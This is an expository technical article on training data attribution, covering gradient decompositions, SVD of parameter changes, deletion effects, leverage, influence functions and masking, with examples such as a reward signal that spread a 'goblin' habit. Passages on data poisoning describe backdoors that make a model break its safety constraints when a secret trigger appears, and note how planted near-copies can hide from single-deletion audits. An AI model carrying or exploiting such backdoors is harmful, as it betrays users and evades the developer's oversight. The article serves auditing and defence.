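# Finding the training examples behind a model's main directions of parameter change

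## What it means to trace a model's training back to its data

Training data attribution is machine learning research that estimates how much each training example affected a particular property of a trained model. The property is usually an output, such as the model's answer to one question, but it can also be a fact about the training itself. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, yet much of their change during training lies along a few directions, and one can ask which examples are responsible for those directions. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) lists several practical reasons for attribution: debugging, choosing training data, auditing safety, and diagnosing contaminated or poisoned datasets.

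### How examples move the parameters

Training measures a model's error on an example with the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The per-example gradient is the vector of derivatives of one example's loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

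In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the computer draws a small random batch of b examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Write θₜ for the parameters after t steps, gᵢ(θₜ) for the gradient of example i at that point, and ηₜ for the learning rate, which scales the step. Then

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −(ηₜ / b) · Σ gᵢ(θₜ), summed over the examples i in the batch.

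The change on the left is an update, and it is a sum with one term per example. Developers also save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The update between two checkpoints is the sum of all the steps in between, so it also splits by example. Adding up every term that belongs to example i gives that example's direct contribution to the update. Computing each term exactly requires the gradient at the parameters used in that step, so someone who has only the checkpoints, perhaps thousands of steps apart, has to approximate.

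This simple sum doesn't hold for Adam, the optimizer family used to train most current models, because Adam rescales each coordinate using past gradients. An example's share of a step therefore depends on earlier batches and on the rest of its own batch. Ignoring this can cause large errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, with the Adam variant AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* At the highest of three learning rates, scores derived for SGD had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the measured effect of dropping an example from a step, compared with 0.73 for scores derived for AdamW.

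### Finding the main direction

Each gradient can be pictured as an arrow starting from one common point. Together the arrows form a cloud, which may be long and thin. Each arrow extends some length along any given line through the common point. The cloud's dominant direction is the line for which the squares of these lengths add up to the largest total.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds this line exactly. The arrows gᵢ form the rows of a matrix G, whose first right singular vector is the unit vector v that maximizes ‖Gv‖², the sum of the squared products gᵢ·v. The second maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. In the decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, the columns of V are these directions, and U shows how strongly each row figures in each of them. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values. The square of the first, divided by the sum of all the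 squares, is the share of the arrows' total squared length that lies along the first line. Both v and −v lie along the same line, so either is a valid answer.

Principal component analysis is the same computation, except that it first subtracts the average arrow from every arrow. This can change the main direction. For example, the squared lengths of the arrows (4, 1) and (4, −1) add up to 34, and the horizontal direction captures 32 of that. Subtracting their average, (4, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose main direction is vertical. The horizontal direction is what the two examples have in common, and the vertical one is how they differ. An auditor may want either, but needs to know which one the software returned.

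Real gradients do concentrate in a few directions. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which the curvature of the loss has a few dominant directions and many nearly flat ones. In their tests on GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters, they kept only the leading singular directions of each layer's gradient matrix and lost little attribution quality. However, "few" can mean thousands, since some of their settings keep 4,096 directions per layer.

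### Starting from an output, or from a direction

Suppose an auditor wants to know what a model learned from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, divide attribution into a model behavior to explain, the training entities to attribute it to (usually single examples), and a measure that links the two. Ordinary attribution starts with a known output, such as a false answer. A method such as TracIn, which compares gradients at saved checkpoints, then scores every training example by its effect on that answer. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, objects that this works only for behavior that somebody has thought to name, and that each new behavior requires another pass over the whole dataset.

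To attribute a direction to training data, the auditor computes a dominant direction of the updates or gradients, ranks the examples by how much each contributed to it, and reads the top ones. The auditor doesn't need to choose an output first, and the top examples also serve as a description of what the direction is about.

An episode at OpenAI suggests why tracing a model's training back to its data might be useful. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff measured this after users complained of an overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked them to include it in their check. The figures did not look especially alarming at the time, but the habit came back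 stronger in GPT-5.4. Staff then found the cause, a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to outputs with creature words. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was known, and a search of its fine-tuning data turned up many examples containing creature words.

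Once someone knows to look for the word "goblin", a text search can find the examples without singular vectors, but identifying the word was the slow part. An auditor who had ranked the fine-tuning examples behind the model's main directions of parameter change might have found many creature metaphors without looking for them. However, OpenAI describes no such analysis, and a verbal tic may well change the parameters too little to show up among the leading directions. Even with a list of examples, the auditor would still have had to find the reward signal that produced them.

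There is firmer evidence that directions can expose a habit nobody had asked about. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the SVD of the change that fine-tuning made to certain weight matrices in three open models, without using the fine-tuning data. (Each of their directions lies in the output of a single layer, not in the whole parameter space.) They ran a million chat transcripts through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe the transcripts that lay furthest along each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. A test of the models' answers confirmed the habit. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as Zhong and Raghunathan know, nobody had documented this before.

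Their method depends on having transcripts that happen to bring the habit out. It also identifies only the direction, not the training examples that gave Qwen its emoji habit. Rosser traced directions back to examples on a small scale, using a relative of SVD called sparse dictionary learning. This broke the gradients of 5,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 shared directions, with no behavior named beforehand. Some of these directions led back to recognizable clusters of examples: simple arithmetic, grammar correction, and replies asking for missing input when an instruction was incomplete. By Rosser's own account, most of the 500 were noise or overly broad mixtures.

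### The deletion effect

A ranking of examples is a claim about causes, whether it started from an output or from a direction, and there is a standard for checking it. Train the model again without the example and see what changes. For an example i and a stated quantity m, the deletion effect is

m(parameters trained without i) − m(parameters trained on everything).

If m is the loss on a test question, a positive effect means that deleting the example raises the loss, so the example was helping. For a direction v, m can be the distance that training moved the parameters along v. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the same difference with the opposite sign and calls it influence, as many papers do. Statisticians also use "influence" for the rate at which m changes when an example's weight in the training loss changes slightly. *Data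 Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup that relates the two quantities through this weight, which starts at 1 for every example. Influence in this second sense is the slope of m at a weight of 1. Deletion lowers the weight to 0, and the slope may change along the way.

The per-example terms in the SGD sum are exact, but they can't replace retraining because they don't measure how the final parameters would differ without a given example. Removing an example from step 100 changes the parameters at step 101, so the later gradients will generally change too. Updates from other examples may then compensate for the missing one or increase the difference.

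Retraining a model without a given example directly tests that example's effect, but testing every example in a dataset of a million would take a million training runs. Even a small experiment takes many runs. Li and colleagues measured the effects of deleting just 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences on GPT2-small. For each of 50 random seeds, used to average out chance, they trained once on all the data and once without each example, for a total of 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would take 51,250 runs, and testing the 232,585 blocks of text in the full corpus would take more than 11 million, each far longer.

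Retraining is repeated with different seeds because the initial parameters and the order of the batches vary from run to run, so the same data can yield different models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They retrained models on random subsets of the data and compared the variance of an output between runs on the same subset with the variance of its average from one subset to another. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the first variance was typically 3.43 times the second. For two language models the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Their formula implies that on CIFAR-10 even a perfect attribution method would correlate at only about 0.77 with the average over five retrainings, a standard number of runs, so a mediocre score against retraining is partly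 due to randomness in the retraining itself.

According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), the effect of removing a group of examples is more stable than the effect of removing one, which may take an extremely large number of runs to estimate reliably. Removing a group also takes less computation, because each group needs only one set of retrainings. Li and colleagues removed the 128 blocks, out of 232,585, that their method ranked as most helpful for a test passage. The model's perplexity on that passage (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) rose by 0.87 on average over ten passages. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.07. Removing the highest-ranked quarter of the corpus raised it by 13.1, though some of that came from the shorter training that a smaller corpus allows.

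The effect of a group of training examples can differ from the sum of its members' effects. If fifty documents state the same fact, the model can still learn it after any one of them is deleted, so each document may have a deletion effect near zero, even though deleting all fifty would remove the fact. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, report that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Most attribution methods still score examples individually, and the obvious way to choose a group is to take the highest scorers. This takes little compute, but as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out, it ignores every interaction between examples.

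Repetition also makes the responsible documents harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one. They then measured the share of the right documents that an attribution method placed at the top of its ranking. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 with TRAK, a widely used gradient-based method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 with EK-FAC, a way of computing influence functions for large models.

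Poisoning is the deliberate planting or altering of training examples to give a model behavior that its developer does not want. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a particular string of characters. In the typical case that Zhong and Raghunathan describe, the model then violates its safety constraints and produces harmful output. An auditor who does not know the trigger has no harmful output to trace back to the data, and if the attacker planted many similar examples, deleting any one of them may have almost no effect.

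## Leverage, residuals and influence in classical statistics

In linear regression, a short formula uses the original fit to calculate exactly how deleting an example would change the model, without retraining it. By the late 1970s, statisticians had built a set of diagnostics around this formula. Its two main quantities, leverage and the residual, have counterparts in neural networks.

### The hat matrix

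Linear regression predicts a number, such as the strength of a wooden beam, by multiplying each of p inputs by a coefficient and adding up the results. The method of least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between targets and predictions. Let the inputs of the n examples form the rows of a matrix X, and let their targets form a vector y. The coefficients are then b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the predictions for the same examples are

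ŷ = Xb = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

H is called the hat matrix because it turns y into "y-hat". Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to the statistician John Tukey. The entry hᵢⱼ is the amount by which the prediction for example i rises when the target of example j rises by 1. An example's leverage, hᵢᵢ or hᵢ for short, is the effect of its target on its own prediction. Since y doesn't appear in H, leverage depends only on the inputs, and an example with unusual inputs has high leverage whether its target is right or wrong.

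Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to p, so the average is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any example whose leverage is more than twice the average. When an example's leverage is 1, the model always fits it exactly, in effect using one coefficient for that example alone.

An example's residual, rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ, is the gap between its target and the model's prediction. Neither leverage nor the residual alone is enough to find the examples that most affect the fit, as Hoaglin and Welsch show with data on ten wooden beams. They predicted each beam's strength from its specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 had the highest leverage, 0.60, because it was both light and dry, while the other light beams were moist. Neither measurement was extreme by itself, and the beam's residual was small, −0.17. Beam 6 had the largest residual, 0.45, but a leverage of only 0.15, and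 removing it changed each coefficient by less than half as much as removing beam 4 did.

Hoaglin and Welsch warn against automatically discarding high-leverage examples, because the most extreme inputs often carry the most information about a coefficient.

### Deleting one example

Write b₍ᵢ₎ for the coefficients that least squares gives without example i, and xᵢ for that example's inputs. The exact effect of the deletion is

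b − b₍ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

To derive this formula, suppose we fit the model without example i and use it to predict that example's target. If the actual target equaled this prediction, adding the example would not change the fit, which would already pass through it. Deleting the example therefore has the same effect on the coefficients as moving its target to this prediction. Let e be the actual target minus the prediction. Moving the target from the prediction to its actual value raises the full model's prediction for the example by hᵢe, which leaves a residual of rᵢ = e − hᵢe, so e = rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Each unit of change in the target changes the coefficients by (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, and multiplying this by e gives the formula.

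A line through the origin fitted to five examples with inputs x = 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 and targets y = 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 has slope Σxy/Σx² = 36/20 = 1.8. It predicts 1.8 for the first four points and 7.2 for the last, so every residual has size 0.8, and the residuals alone give no reason to suspect one point more than another. The leverages, xᵢ²/20, are 0.05 for the first four points and 0.8 for the last.

By the formula, deleting the last point lowers the slope by (4/20) · 0.8/0.2 = 0.8, to exactly 1. Deleting any other point raises it by (1/20) · 0.8/0.95, or about 0.04. The last point therefore has 19 times the effect of any other, even though all the residuals are the same size.

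Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined leverage and the residual into a single number, now known as Cook's distance:

Dᵢ = (tᵢ²/p) · hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

Here tᵢ is the residual divided by its own standard error, s√(1 − hᵢ), where s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − p. The distance measures how far deleting an example moves the whole set of coefficients, relative to their uncertainty. In the five-point example, it is 16 for the last point and 0.044 for each of the others.

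Cook tried the measure on a dataset relating employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The largest distance belonged to 1951, which Cook notes was the first full year of the Korean conflict. That year had neither the largest standardized residual nor the highest leverage, so a search for the extremes of either quantity would have missed it. However, the distance alone doesn't show why an example is important. Cook gives four hypothetical points with the same distance but leverages from 0.25 to 0.9. The two with lower leverage could be outliers in their targets, while for the other two one would have to inspect the inputs.

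Cook also defined a version of the distance for any single combination of the coefficients, and showed that it can't exceed p times the ordinary distance Dᵢ. So if Dᵢ is small enough, deleting example i alone can't move the fit far in any direction, relative to the uncertainty in that direction.

### Why a small change in weight can mislead

Most models have no exact deletion formula, so statisticians turned to influence, the response to a small change in an example's weight. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis and credits the general formula to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). The formula multiplies the example's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. It works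 for any smooth loss with an invertible Hessian and is the basis of the influence functions that researchers now use on neural networks.

For least squares, the influence of example i on the coefficients is (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ, which is the deletion formula without the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ). Leaving out this factor makes little difference when leverage is low, but in the five-point example the influence formula gives 0.16 for the last point, a fifth of the true 0.8.

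The error comes from treating the fitted slope as a linear function of the last point's weight. If that weight is w, the slope is (4 + 32w)/(4 + 16w), which falls at a rate of 0.16 per unit of weight removed near w = 1, but 4 near w = 0. Halving the weight only lowers the slope from 1.80 to 1.67, because the point still dominates the fit, and most of the drop comes as the remaining weight is removed. The influence estimate is equivalent to moving the last target from 8 to 7.2, which is on the fitted line, whereas deleting the point is equivalent to moving it to 4.

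When influence underestimates the effect of removing an example, the error may be harmless if the ranking of examples stays the same, but the ranking can also change. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 1,000 points scattered around a line of slope −1 and one distant point at x = y = 1,000,000. With the distant point included, the fitted slope was nearly +1. Influence was then used to choose the one point whose removal would lower the slope most, and it selected one of the 1,000 ordinary points. The distant point had pulled the line so close to itself that its residual, and therefore its influence, was almost zero. Scoring each point by the exact effect of deleting it correctly identified the distant point.

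### Leverage in nonlinear models

A neural network has no hat matrix, because its predictions are not a fixed linear function of its training targets. But one can still measure how much a prediction changes after moving one target slightly and refitting. St. Laurent and Cook extended leverage to nonlinear regression in 1992 and 1993. In 1998 Wei, Hu and Fung defined generalized leverage for a wide class of models as the matrix of derivatives ∂ŷ/∂y, which for least squares is the hat matrix H. Outside least squares, this matrix may lack H's convenient properties, such as a diagonal that sums to the number of parameters.

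In *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) extended the definition to predictions on new inputs. Their matrix J has one row per prediction and one column per training target. They proved that an example's influence on a prediction is the prediction's response to that example's target, multiplied by the example's residual.

The proof is short. Let fⱼ be the model's output for example j, wⱼ the example's weight, and ½(fⱼ − yⱼ)² its loss. At a minimum of the weighted average loss over N examples, the gradient is zero:

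(1/N) · Σ wⱼ (fⱼ − yⱼ) ∇fⱼ = 0.

Now start from weights of 1 and raise the target yⱼ by a small amount δ. The left side changes by −(δ/N)∇fⱼ. If one raises the weight wⱼ by δ instead, it changes by −(δ/N)rⱼ∇fⱼ. In both cases the parameters must shift to bring the gradient back to zero, and to first order that shift is the inverse Hessian times the opposite of the change. The two changes differ only by the factor rⱼ, so the two shifts do too. For any prediction ŷᵢ, therefore,

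∂ŷᵢ/∂wⱼ = (∂ŷᵢ/∂yⱼ) · rⱼ.

In the five-point example, the slope changes by 4/20 = 0.2 for each unit change in the last target. Multiplying this by the residual of 0.8 gives the influence of 0.16.

The argument holds for any smooth function of the final parameters, not just the prediction ŷᵢ, so it also applies to their position along a fixed direction. It requires training to have reached a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible. The identity has the same form for the standard losses of logistic and Poisson regression. For a classifier with many classes, such as a language model predicting the next word, each example has one residual per class, and its influence is the sum of the corresponding products.

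Geertsema and Geertsema tested J by changing training targets, refitting the model from its existing parameters, and comparing the resulting shifts in its predictions with those J predicted. They used small networks with one hidden layer, on three tabular datasets with between 2,000 and a million training examples each and on 2,000 images of handwritten digits. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average shift. J's R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 on the tabular datasets and 0.92 on the digits. When they used influence to predict the same shifts, its R² was below zero on all four datasets.

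The experiments changed targets and deleted no examples, whereas influence measures the effect of changing weights, as Geertsema and Geertsema point out. The tests therefore show that influence can't be used to answer questions about wrong targets, but those negative scores don't show that it estimates the effect of changing weights poorly. For instance, in a set of Californian house prices, every value above $500,000 appears as $500,001. Raising these capped values by 20% and refitting produced shifts that J predicted with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.24 for influence.

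The accuracy of J also depended on using the exact Hessian, which is feasible for networks as small as these, with at most about 41,000 parameters. J's score on the digits fell to 0.74 with a common approximation to the Hessian. The test also favored J because the networks were refitted from their existing parameters, whereas training from a fresh start can lead to a different solution.

### When a model fits its data almost perfectly

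As a model fits its training data more closely, its residuals shrink. By the identity, the influence of every example shrinks in proportion unless J grows to compensate. Geertsema and Geertsema call this interpolation collapse. It has a simple closed form in kernel ridge regression, which can fit any set of targets exactly once its penalty on complexity falls to zero. As the penalty falls, the residuals and influences go to zero, but J approaches a finite limit. In the limit, each training prediction equals its target, so every training example has a leverage of 1.

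A small influence can therefore mean that an example had little effect or that the model has memorized it. Suppose a parameter θ affects only one training example, whose target is 10, and training minimizes (θ − 10)² + 0.01θ². The solution is θ ≈ 9.90, with a residual of 0.099 and a leverage of 0.99. Removing a small fraction of the example's weight lowers θ at a rate of 0.098 per unit of weight, but deleting the example sends θ to zero, a change about 100 times as large as that rate would give.

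Leverage can shrink as well. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two classes, an example's leverage contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability. This factor is small when the model is confident. But confident predictions also reduce the total curvature, which makes the inverse Hessian in the same formula larger and can offset the small factor. A well-fitted example therefore has a small residual by definition, but whether it keeps its leverage depends on the rest of the data.

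Multiplying an example's leverage by its squared residual gives its self-influence, the rate at which its own loss would rise as its weight fell. In *TICDA*, Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026) used self-influence to find labeling errors with tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that make predictions for a new table after reading labeled rows from it, with no further training. They fitted a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to a network's internal representations of the rows and ranked the rows by self-influence in that regression. When they corrupted 20% of the labels in 38 datasets, a randomly chosen corrupted row ranked above a randomly chosen clean one 88% of the time with one network and 89% with another. Removing each row in turn and measuring the actual effect did worse with the second network, at 80%. Wrong labels tend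 to produce large residuals, but self-influence will miss those that the model has already learned to reproduce, because their residuals are small.

### Correcting the underestimate

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) restores the missing factor for a wider class of models. It scores each example using the Hessian of the loss without that example, which accounts for how deletion changes the curvature. For logistic regression and other generalized linear models, this is the same as dividing ordinary influence by 1 − hᵢ, with a suitably generalized leverage, and it takes almost no extra computation. It corrects the estimate in the five-point example from 0.16 to 0.8 and gives the full 9.90 for the memorized example. Both results are exact because squared loss has constant curvature, but for other losses the score is an approximation.

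Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate the effect of deleting a group by adding up the scores of its members. They tested this on five classification tasks with images, emails and sound recordings. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to fixed features and deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Ordinary influence usually underestimated the measured effects, while the rescaled estimates mostly matched them. The two methods differed most when the number of parameters approached or exceeded the number of examples. They agreed when there were far more examples than parameters, or a strong penalty on large coefficients.

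Their results also explain why ordinary influence often ranks groups of examples correctly even though it underestimates their effects. If all examples have similar leverage, the factor that ordinary influence leaves out is about the same for each, so omitting it changes the scale of the estimates but not their order. When leverages differ, the order can change. In a task of classifying cats and dogs, some groups with larger estimated effects had smaller actual effects.

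The correction also helped with simple poisoning. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabeled image to the training set of a truck-versus-automobile classifier, then estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that image. Over repeated trials, rescaled influence came much closer to the true change than uncorrected influence did. But they don't expect it to be a secure defense against poisoning in general, and they tested only logistic regression. The method still needs the inverse Hessian, which is too large to compute for a big network.

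### How influence is spread across examples

In classical statistics, the examples far outnumber the parameters. As the number of examples n grows, an example's influence converges to a value that depends only on the example and the population the data came from. Fisher and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, the squared error of the estimated influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic terms. This convergence fails when there are about as many parameters as examples, because each example's influence then depends on all the others.

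Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, measured an example's influence as the squared distance that deleting it moves the parameters, multiplied by n. For linear models with random Gaussian inputs, the distribution of influence across the training set approaches a fixed shape as the data and the model grow together. In a simulated logistic regression with 4,000 parameters and 8,000 examples, most examples had low to moderate influence, and the number with higher influence dropped quickly. The more influential examples tended to lie near the boundary between the two classes, where the model was least certain.

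For squared loss, the limiting distribution is that of a squared normal variable, with a scale proportional to the model's error on new data. The top 5% of examples therefore account for about 28% of the total, and the top 1% for about 8%. Under these assumptions, no small set of examples determines the fit, and a list of the top 20 would leave out most of what shaped it.

Random Gaussian inputs in many dimensions all lie at about the same distance from the center, so their leverages are nearly equal and differences in influence come mostly from the residuals. Real training data can be far more uneven, with rare topics, extreme examples and thousands of near-copies. Cui's calculation is best taken as a baseline for data without such structure.

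### Masking

Even exact formulas for deleting a single point can understate the joint influence of near-copies. Adding a second copy of the point (4, 8) to the five-point example raises the slope slightly, from 1.80 to 1.89. Deleting one copy then lowers the slope by only 0.09, because the other copy keeps the line nearly in place, while deleting both lowers it by 0.89. The two individual effects are exact, but they add up to 0.18, a fifth of the joint effect. The second copy also reduces the original point's leverage, from 0.8 to 0.44, and its residual.

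Statisticians call this masking. Huang and colleagues proved that it can hide an effect completely, using a line fitted through the origin and two outliers with the same input and slightly different targets. As the pair moves farther from the rest of the data, the sum of the effects of deleting each outlier alone approaches zero, regardless of the effect of deleting both. For larger groups, *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) describes how every member can have small leverage and a residual close to zero while the group has high leverage.

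Rescaled influence has the same problem because it also adds up the effects of single deletions. It would give the same 0.18 for the pair of points at (4, 8). Rubinstein and Hopkins proved a guarantee for groups, but it assumes that different examples pull the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, and near-copies violate that assumption.

Masking can also occur without exact copies. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points with a downward trend and a distant cluster of 10 more. The fitted slope was 0.52 with all 1,010 points and −0.99 without the cluster. They looked for the 10 points whose removal would lower the slope most. Ranking points by influence and ranking them by the exact effect of deleting each one alone both selected a mixture of clustered and ordinary points, and removing either selection left the slope positive.

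A greedy search worked. It deletes the highest-scoring point, refits the model, rescores the remaining points and repeats. With the two copies of (4, 8), deleting the first lowers the slope by 0.09. The effect of deleting the other then rises to 0.8, and the search removes it next. In the test with 1,010 points, the search picked out exactly the 10 in the cluster. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* instead measures the leverage of suspicious points against a part of the data that a robust method has classified as clean, so that the suspicious points can't hide one another.

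A greedy search requires a new fit after every deletion, which is quick for a regression but means another training run for a neural network. It can also fail on data designed to defeat it. Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which the version that computes exact deletion effects failed, but they constructed artificial ones on which it did, and someone who plants poisoned examples need not keep the data realistic.

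## What counts as a dominant direction of learning

A neural network's gradients change as it trains, so finding the examples behind a direction requires first defining the direction. Researchers use at least four definitions, which can produce perpendicular directions.

### Four definitions

Let θ₀, θ₁, …, θₖ be the saved checkpoints and dₜ = θₜ − θₜ₋₁ the updates between them. L is the average loss over the training data, and v is a unit vector.

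| Direction | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading update direction | the v that maximizes Σ (dₜ·v)² over all updates | where the parameters moved most, including back-and-forth motion |
| Leading gradient direction | the v that maximizes Σ (gᵢ(θ)·v)² over all examples | where the examples pull hardest at one point in training |
| Net displacement | v = (θₖ − θ₀) / ‖θₖ − θ₀‖ | where the parameters ended up, relative to the start |
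| Top curvature direction | the v that maximizes vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian of L at θ | where the loss curves most steeply |

The leading update direction is the first right singular vector of the matrix with rows dₜ, and the leading gradient direction is the first right singular vector of the matrix with rows gᵢ. The top curvature direction is the Hessian's first eigenvector. Each of these three definitions also gives further directions, perpendicular to the earlier ones, whereas net displacement is a single vector.

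Even a two-parameter model shows how much the definitions can differ. Its loss is ½(100x² + y²), a valley with steep walls along x and a gentle slope along y, and gradient descent starts from x = 0.1, y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.02. Each step shrinks y by 2% and turns x into −x, so the model keeps bouncing between the walls. After 100 steps, x is back at 0.1 and y has fallen to 0.13.

About 99.8% of the updates' squared length lies along x. Curvature is also highest along x, where the second derivative is 100, compared with 1 along y. But the net displacement and all the improvement are along y. The loss falls from 1 to 0.51, while the part that depends on x stays at 0.5. An auditor who looked for the examples behind the leading update direction would be explaining the bouncing along x rather than the drop in loss.

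### When the definitions agree

For SGD, one formula links the updates, the gradients and the net displacement, provided the stretch of training is short enough that the gradients hardly change. Let ḡ be the average gradient over the dataset and S the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients around it. Suppose training draws random batches of b examples, with learning rate η, and saves a checkpoint every s steps. The leading update direction is the top eigenvector of the average of dₜdₜᵀ, whose expected value is

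η²s² · (ḡḡᵀ + S/(bs)).

For the per-example gradients, the same average is ḡḡᵀ + S. The leading update and gradient directions therefore agree, apart from sampling noise, when each batch has one example and a checkpoint is saved after every step. With larger batches or more widely spaced checkpoints, the differences between examples average out, and the leading update direction moves closer to ḡ, which lies on the same line as the net displacement.

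Centering undoes this. The average update is the net displacement divided by the number of updates, so subtracting it removes the net displacement completely.

The formula is only a guide to real training, where Adam rescales the gradients, which also change as the parameters move. It also fails in the valley, because the gradient along x changes sign at every step.

For a classifier, the directions of curvature need not match the directions of the gradients, because the two depend on different labels. The main part of the Hessian is the Gauss–Newton matrix, also called the Fisher matrix. It equals the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ if each example's label is drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities. The gradients used in training are computed from the actual labels.

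In *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, Liao and Kyrillidis (2026) trained small image classifiers with ten classes using plain SGD. They compared the subspace spanned by the top nine eigenvectors of the Hessian (all combinations of those nine directions) with the subspace spanned by the top nine eigenvectors of S. The two subspaces overlapped almost perfectly in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and in a two-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

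Nine is one less than the number of classes. Liao and Kyrillidis split S into differences between classes and differences within them. The part between classes is

Σ (n꜀/n) · (g꜀ − ḡ)(g꜀ − ḡ)ᵀ, summed over the classes c,

where g꜀ is the average gradient of the n꜀ examples in class c, and n is the size of the dataset. The weighted deviations g꜀ − ḡ add up to zero, so ten classes give at most nine independent directions. These nine matched the top subspace of S closely throughout training. Tracing one of them back to its examples would probably tell an auditor little more than which class each image belongs to.

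The same analysis helps explain why the top curvature subspace changes slowly after the start of training. Earlier work found that this subspace barely changes between checkpoints, which would happen anyway if the parameters barely moved. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore divided the change in the subspace by how far the parameters had moved. By this measure, only the nine-dimensional subspace was consistently stable. A smaller subspace leaves out some of a set of directions that rotate among themselves, and a larger one includes unstable directions.

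They also proved a limit on how fast the class-gradient subspace can turn when training follows the gradient continuously. The limit is low when the class gradients are well separated and the product of the Hessian and the gradient has only a small component outside the subspace. Both conditions held in the two networks where the subspace was stable.

The results were different for a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's signals using statistics of the current batch. Its large eigenvalues were not clearly separate from the small ones, and its top curvature subspace was unstable and overlapped the class-gradient subspace by only about 0.6. The usual comparison of consecutive checkpoints still gave an overlap close to 1, so it would not have revealed the instability. These experiments don't show how many directions to expect in a language model,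 where the "classes" are tens of thousands of possible next words, or whether those directions would be stable.

### How concentrated the motion is

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter transformer on simple stories, using AdamW for 10,000 steps and saving a checkpoint every 200. For each of the model's eight blocks, Xu built a matrix whose rows were the displacements of the block's parameters from their starting values, θₜ − θ₀, and computed its SVD. Xu did two runs with different random seeds, and in every block of both runs, one direction accounted for 78% to 81% of the total squared length of the displacements.

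Xu deliberately left the data uncentered, so that the rows measured displacement from the start of the path rather than from its middle. For steady motion in a straight line, centering would keep the direction but discard about three quarters of the squared length.

A random walk also gives a share of about 80%, so a share that high does not by itself show that training had a preferred direction. In a space with millions of dimensions, independent random steps are nearly perpendicular. If they are also equally long, the dot product of the positions after s and t steps is the smaller of s and t, times the squared length of a step. For a long walk, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these products is 8/π², or 81%, of the sum of all the eigenvalues. The share is high because all the later positions include the same early steps. The individual steps would make a better test, since 50 perpendicular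 steps of equal length have no leading direction, and any direction formed by combining them accounts for only 2% of their total squared length.

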